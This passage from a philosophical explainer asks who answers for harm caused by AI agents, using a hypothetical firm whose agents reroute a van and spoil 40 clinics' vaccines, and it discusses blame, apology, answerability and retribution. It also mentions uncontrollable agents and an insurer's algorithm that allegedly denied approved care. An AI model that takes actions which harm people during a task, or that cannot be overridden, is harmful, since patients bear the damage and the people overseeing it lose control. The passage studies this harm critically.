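Shutdown is the last resort. List says that sanctions on a company can target its permission to operate, and Leibo and colleagues suggest cutting off an agent's access to networks or computing power. Either would stop the firm from spoiling anything else, but it would also end the income the firm needs to pay its debts. If the firm makes $60,000 a year, it could pay the missing $300,000 in five years, while a closed firm could offer only the money from selling its vans. Patients may also be waiting for other medicines the firm delivers. A regulator should therefore stop the vaccine deliveries first and close the whole firm only if the agents can't deliver anything safely. Before the firm closes, someone has to hand the remaining orders to another carrier and copy the agents' records, which may be the only evidence of why the vaccines spoiled.

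The owner could also copy the agents and open a new company the next morning, with the same software and none of the debts. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which someone sets up to escape an old company's liabilities. They suggest keeping a permanent record of where each agent came from and having model providers check a register of sanctioned agents before serving an agent. Where the owner is known, a simpler safeguard is to refuse the new company a license until the 40 clinics have their money.

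## What repair without blame leaves undone

Suppose the 40 clinics get all their money and new vaccines, and the engineer fixes the routing so that the agents never spoil another shipment. One clinic manager still had to call 60 families and cancel their children's appointments. Money and better routing don't provide the explanation and apology that the manager may want, or the punishment that some of the parents may want to see.

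Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the responsibility gap is really at least four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | In the vaccine case | What repair and prevention do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Nobody was negligent | Little, apart from compensating the clinics |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to each other | The engineer can't say why the agents changed the route | Help, if the firm finds the cause |
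| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to the public | The health authority can't tell patients what went wrong | Help, if the firm shares what it finds |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to fulfil them | Nobody saw it as their job to check refrigerated routes | Fill most of the gap |

Active responsibility is the only one of the four that is forward-looking, so the firm's duties fill that gap most directly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this gap can arise in two ways. A manager at a technology company may sincerely believe that limiting the harm its products do is someone else's job. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know the law of war but be unable to follow it because they lack the training or the strength to resist their superiors. The firm deals with the first problem by telling the engineer to check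 refrigerated routes, and with the second by giving the engineer enough time to do it.

Public accountability matters here if the health authority hired the carrier. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors that ran welfare software for US states and could not or would not explain the software's mistakes. A health authority could avoid this by requiring the carrier, in the contract, to hand over its agents' records after an accident.

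The culpability gap is the hardest to fill. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, blame expresses the feelings of people who have suffered a wrong, strengthens commitment to shared norms, discourages bad behavior and can help victims get compensation. The clinics have already been compensated, and the new routing prevents the same accident, but neither remedy expresses the feelings of the people who were wronged.

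### Whether the director can apologize for the firm

In September 2015, Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, apologized in a video after the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of cheating on emissions tests. Fortune (2015) reported that he addressed the apology to customers, regulators and the public, and said the deception went against everything the company stood for. Storrs-Fox points out that the title of Collins's *I, Volkswagen* alludes to this apology.

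Winterkorn said "I", but he was presumably speaking for the company. Collins's account explains how one person could speak personally and for a company at once. If a company's moral self-awareness can occur in an individual member, the delivery firm's director can feel remorse on the firm's behalf and express it in a letter to the clinics.

The director would have to make clear who was apologizing. Holder (2017), in *Whose Wrong Is It Anyway?*, says that an official apology succeeds only if the speaker is in the right position to give it and unmistakably speaking in an official role. Holder is writing about public officials, but the same seems true of companies. A tearful call from the engineer to a clinic might be kind, but it wouldn't be the firm's apology.

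An apology of this kind is weak evidence that a company is fit for blame. LeBar (2019) discusses Mitsubishi's apology to Murphy, one of thousands of Allied prisoners of war whom the company had wronged. Murphy and the executives treated the matter as a grave moral wrong by Mitsubishi. LeBar warns against concluding too quickly from this that the company is a morally responsible agent, though the conclusion is a natural one. The clinics might likewise accept the director's apology and feel better for it even if Collins is wrong about companies.

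It is also unclear what the director would be apologizing for. Wringe (2024) agrees with the philosopher Andrew I. Cohen that groups can and sometimes should apologize for their wrongs. Cohen thinks of an apology as an offer to repair wrongdoing. If nobody did anything wrong, the director may seem to have only regret to offer, and the baker across the street can offer that too.

But the director can say more than the baker. If the firm promised usable vaccines, the director can truthfully write, "We owed you usable vaccines, we didn't deliver them, and we are going to put that right." This goes beyond regret because it admits that the clinics had a claim on the firm, but it isn't a full apology because it doesn't admit fault. The director shouldn't invent carelessness to make the statement sound better. If the firm promised only to take reasonable care, the director is much closer to the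 baker's position.

An all-AI firm could send 40 well-written apologies within a minute, acknowledging the broken promise and saying what it would do next. Those apologies would have some value, but on Collins's account the firm would feel no remorse, and a clinic manager who knew this would probably find them hollow.

### Taking responsibility by saying so

An explanation may matter more to the clinics than an apology. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener understands responsibility as *moral answerability*, which means being someone whom others can sensibly ask to give reasons for what they did. An engineer who explains why the tests seemed thorough enough is answering for them, while a technician who reads out the agents' logs is only reporting what happened.

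Kiener has also argued that suitably placed people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI by declaring that they are. The director could tell the clinics, "I will answer for this." The director would then owe them an explanation, and probably an apology and some follow-up.

People can create a duty just by speaking, as they do whenever they make a promise. Kiener thinks that people who have suffered harm want to be able to insist on an explanation or waive it, as they could with a promise. They want someone to owe them the explanation, because that treats them as people with a say in what happens next rather than as damaged property. Only someone involved with the AI system can take on this duty. If the baker claimed responsibility for the vaccines, the clinics would be puzzled or even insulted.

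Kiener argues that wanting someone to owe us something doesn't make it so. We may wish our neighbor had a duty to paint our house, but the neighbor still has no such duty. On this view, the clinics' need for an explanation doesn't by itself oblige the director to give one, so the declaration is still needed.

Other philosophers, Champagne and Tonkens, suggested in 2015 that a military commander could agree in advance to take the *blame* and punishment for whatever the autonomous weapons under their command did. Kiener objects that blame requires fault. If the commander was at fault, others could blame them without the agreement, and if the commander wasn't, the agreement can't make blame fair, just as people don't deserve hatred merely because they say they do.

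Champagne and Tonkens could fall back on strict legal liability instead of blame. But making every commander accept it would punish people for serious crimes they could neither foresee nor control, and letting commanders refuse might leave nobody to hold liable. Answerability is a much lighter burden, so an organization can reasonably make it a condition of a job. The delivery firm could require every new director to agree to answer for the agents' accidents.

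Nyholm and Lang similarly recommend that the people involved with opaque medical AI voluntarily take some responsibility, even when they are not, strictly speaking, to blame.

Politicians often say they take full responsibility and then do nothing, so clinics would be right to be wary when the director says the same. The declaration is worth having only if the director then takes their calls. If the director doesn't, the clinics can at least complain that the director broke a definite commitment.

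### Responsibility abundance

In his more recent work, Kiener argues that many people are answerable before anyone volunteers to be. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault. His main example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. It would be appalling if the driver told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

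AI accidents usually have several causes. In another of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a self-driving car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fits tires that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up and skids. Neither the software nor the tires would have caused the crash alone, and neither person was careless. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because another person's contribution doesn't excuse one's own. If Carol had instead built only a faulty back-up system that never ran, she wouldn't be answerable for the crash.

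The director set the delivery firm's aims and the engineer configured its agents. Both had an obligation to guard against spoiled shipments, so both are answerable. The bookkeeper probably isn't, but some of the AI developer's staff may be, depending on what they had to guard against when they built the model. Kiener therefore thinks AI produces *responsibility abundance* rather than a responsibility gap.

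Having too many answerable people is also a problem. If 30 people at the developer are answerable along with the director and the engineer, and all 40 clinics want to hear from each of them, that makes 1,280 conversations. Nobody will hold that many, but Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust for the clinics to pick out one person. This gives him a second use for taking responsibility. If the director volunteers, the clinics can fairly put their questions to the director alone.

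The clinics may still not get the explanation they want. Kiener allows a short answer without a detailed account of what happened. A lorry driver may only be able to say "I did my best", but a clinic manager wants to know why the van changed its route. If the engineer can't find out, much of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's moral accountability gap can remain open even if the firm has several answerable people.

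### The wish to see someone punished

Some of the parents may not care about explanations. Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that when robots do serious harm, people will look for someone who deserves punishment and often find nobody. Danaher calls this a *retribution gap* and thinks it is harder to fill than a compensation gap, which strict liability or an insurance fund can cover.

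The argument depends on a claim about psychology and a claim about desert. Danaher cites evidence that people readily see events as someone's doing, punish rule-breakers even when doing so hurts their own interests, and match the punishment to the offender's blame. But robots probably lack the mental capacities that would make them deserve punishment. Their makers may not have intended or foreseen what the robots would do, and any blame the makers deserve may be spread thinly across a large team. Punishing the company doesn't seem to satisfy people. After the 2008 financial crisis, many wanted individual bankers punished, not only their banks.

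A believer in retribution could reply that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this, but sees a problem in people wanting to punish someone when nobody deserves it. Danaher expects that people may find a scapegoat, lose faith in the law and seek their own justice, or become more open to responses that aim to reduce harm instead of giving wrongdoers what they deserve. Some reformers would welcome the last result.

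One way to fill the gap would be to treat a company's senior managers like military commanders who answer for their troops. This could encourage managers to install kill switches, but it might also satisfy the public by punishing someone who doesn't deserve it. Danaher points to Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Allies executed for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, even though his communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes.

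In the vaccine case, the most likely scapegoat is the engineer. Firing the engineer would probably calm some of the parents, but it would be unjust and could make the firm's deliveries less safe. It would be better for an outsider to investigate and publish the results, because the parents have little reason to believe the firm when it says nobody was careless.

### How people blame humans and machines

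Three studies by Meier and colleagues, with a total of 628 people, provide some evidence about whom the parents might blame. Participants blamed norm-breakers whether they were human or machine. In the stories they read, a human and a machine each acted independently, whereas earlier research had mostly looked at one agent alone or at a human supervising a machine. In the third study, there was a trade-off between blaming the human and blaming the machine.

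These results suggest that strangeness and fear aren't the only reasons people blame machines. They also suggest that people treat blame somewhat like a pie, so that the more they blame the software, the less they blame the humans. Kiener rejects the pie model of responsibility. If the engineer had ignored a failed test, that carelessness would be just as bad whether or not the agents had also broken a rule.

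Danaher describes older experiments in which blame depended on things that have little to do with who deserves it. People held a delivery robot more responsible if it was more autonomous, which is perhaps reasonable, but less responsible if it explained what it was doing. In another experiment, people held robots more responsible the more humanlike the robots looked. Danaher worries that manufacturers could use these tendencies to shift blame from themselves to their robots. A firm that gives its agents first names and job titles, as HurumoAI did, might shift blame this way without trying to.

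These experiments describe how people assign blame, not who deserves it. Judging a short story is also different from losing a shipment of vaccines, and the studies by Meier and colleagues compared individual humans and machines, not organizations. Their findings are more useful for predicting how the clinics will react and for warning the firm not to encourage them to blame the software.

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, take a different approach. They hold that AI systems can't be responsible for anything, because they lack moral understanding and the capacity to make repairs. But they think that when people blame AI anyway, their complaints contain clues about what failed. They sort the complaints into three kinds:

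- **Ignorance:** people don't understand how the system works, which suggests that its makers or users explained too little.
- **Diminished control:** people felt unable to overrule the system, which suggests that it took over decisions that humans should have kept.
- **Condemnation:** people think the system did something unacceptable, which suggests that its design or use broke a shared norm.

If one clinic writes, "I saw the van going the wrong way and nobody could stop it," the firm should ask why there was no way to reach a human. If another writes, "You don't gamble with a child's vaccine," it should ask how much weight its aims give to speed. These are sensible uses of an angry email, but *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* is an opinion article. It builds on earlier experiments but doesn't test whether sorting complaints this way leads investigators to the right cause.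 A clinic that dialed the wrong number may complain that the agents ignored its call. The firm should treat complaints as leads and check them against its records.

### A shield for the people who profit

Critics may suspect that blame-free responsibility is convenient for the owner. The firm spoils vaccines, pays what it can from its own account and promises to do better. Nobody is blamed, since the firm isn't fit for blame and the owner can say that the firm did it.

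Killoran and Park describe a 2023 lawsuit in which the families of deceased patients alleged that an algorithm used by the American insurer UnitedHealth Group had denied care that doctors had approved. The families claimed that the company knew the tool was wrong 90 percent of the time, but expected fewer than 1 percent of patients to appeal and counted on that. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If the families are right, blaming the algorithm would protect the people who chose to keep using it.

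A duty to repair doesn't cancel anyone's blame. If the engineer had ignored a failed test, the firm would still owe the clinics their money, and the engineer would also deserve blame. The vaccine case has no guilty human only because it was set up that way. In a real company, asking many people to answer for their part in an accident, as Kiener proposes, is a good way to discover that one of them was careless. Kiener says that blame may then be appropriate.

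Responsibility abundance also makes it harder for executives to avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Kiener thinks executives have their own obligation to give ethics and safety enough weight against commercial goals. If they contributed to the harm, they have to answer for it even if they never worked on the system.

But this doesn't cover everyone who profits. An investor who bought shares in the delivery firm and never asked about its vans probably had no obligation to guard vaccines, so on Kiener's account they have nothing to answer for. The investor might lose money, but that isn't the same as having to answer to the clinics. And some people wouldn't mind answering if nothing else followed from it.

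The objection is most serious when owners remove humans from decisions so that nobody can be blamed. But removing them is itself a human decision. If an owner told the director by email not to look at route changes, so that nobody could later say the director knew, the clinics could fairly blame the owner for the email. The owner could not argue in defense that the firm is unfit for blame, because the owner made it so on purpose.

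### Whether the gap is a real loss

Some philosophers see little to regret here. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) accepts that AI produces responsibility gaps but denies that they threaten anything we ought to care about. Gogoshin thinks blame is valuable mainly because it encourages responsible behavior and reduces harm, aims we can pursue in other ways, and cites research on the damage blame does. On retribution, Gogoshin reports the philosopher Königs's view that legal sanctions with purely forward-looking aims can satisfy the public's desire for justice.

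Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a related argument by Simpson and Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse even when nobody is to blame, and we accept this if the engineers took every reasonable precaution. Simpson and Müller think we can accept AI accidents on similar terms, provided the risk is as low as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people are still arguing about what it means for AI.

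Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a responsibility gap. Kiener points out that nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, yet no one calls that a gap. A gap requires a need for responsibility as well as an absence of it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) finds the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about control.

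The view that the gap is harmless is fairly convincing for a single honest accident. If the clinics have their money, new doses, a true explanation and a director who takes their calls, it is hard to say what they lose by having nobody to blame. The view is less convincing for a whole industry. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can regularly and legitimately avoid blame have less incentive to be careful. Liability can replace some of that incentive, but not for an employee who has no money at stake.

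Storrs-Fox therefore wants mixed groups of humans and AI agents to be organized so that blame remains possible. He expects this to close many of the gaps, because when an AI agent acts as a member of a group that is fit for blame, its action is also the group's action. He thinks this will often be a reason to require AI agents, as far as possible, to act only as members of mixed groups. Such a rule would count against all-AI firms and agents that work for nobody.

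For the delivery firm, the rule might require a human to approve each change to a refrigerated route. At 20 changes a day and ten minutes each, this would take three hours and 20 minutes a day, which seems reasonable for vaccines but would be excessive for shampoo. An employee given only ten seconds for each change would be there mainly to take the blame.
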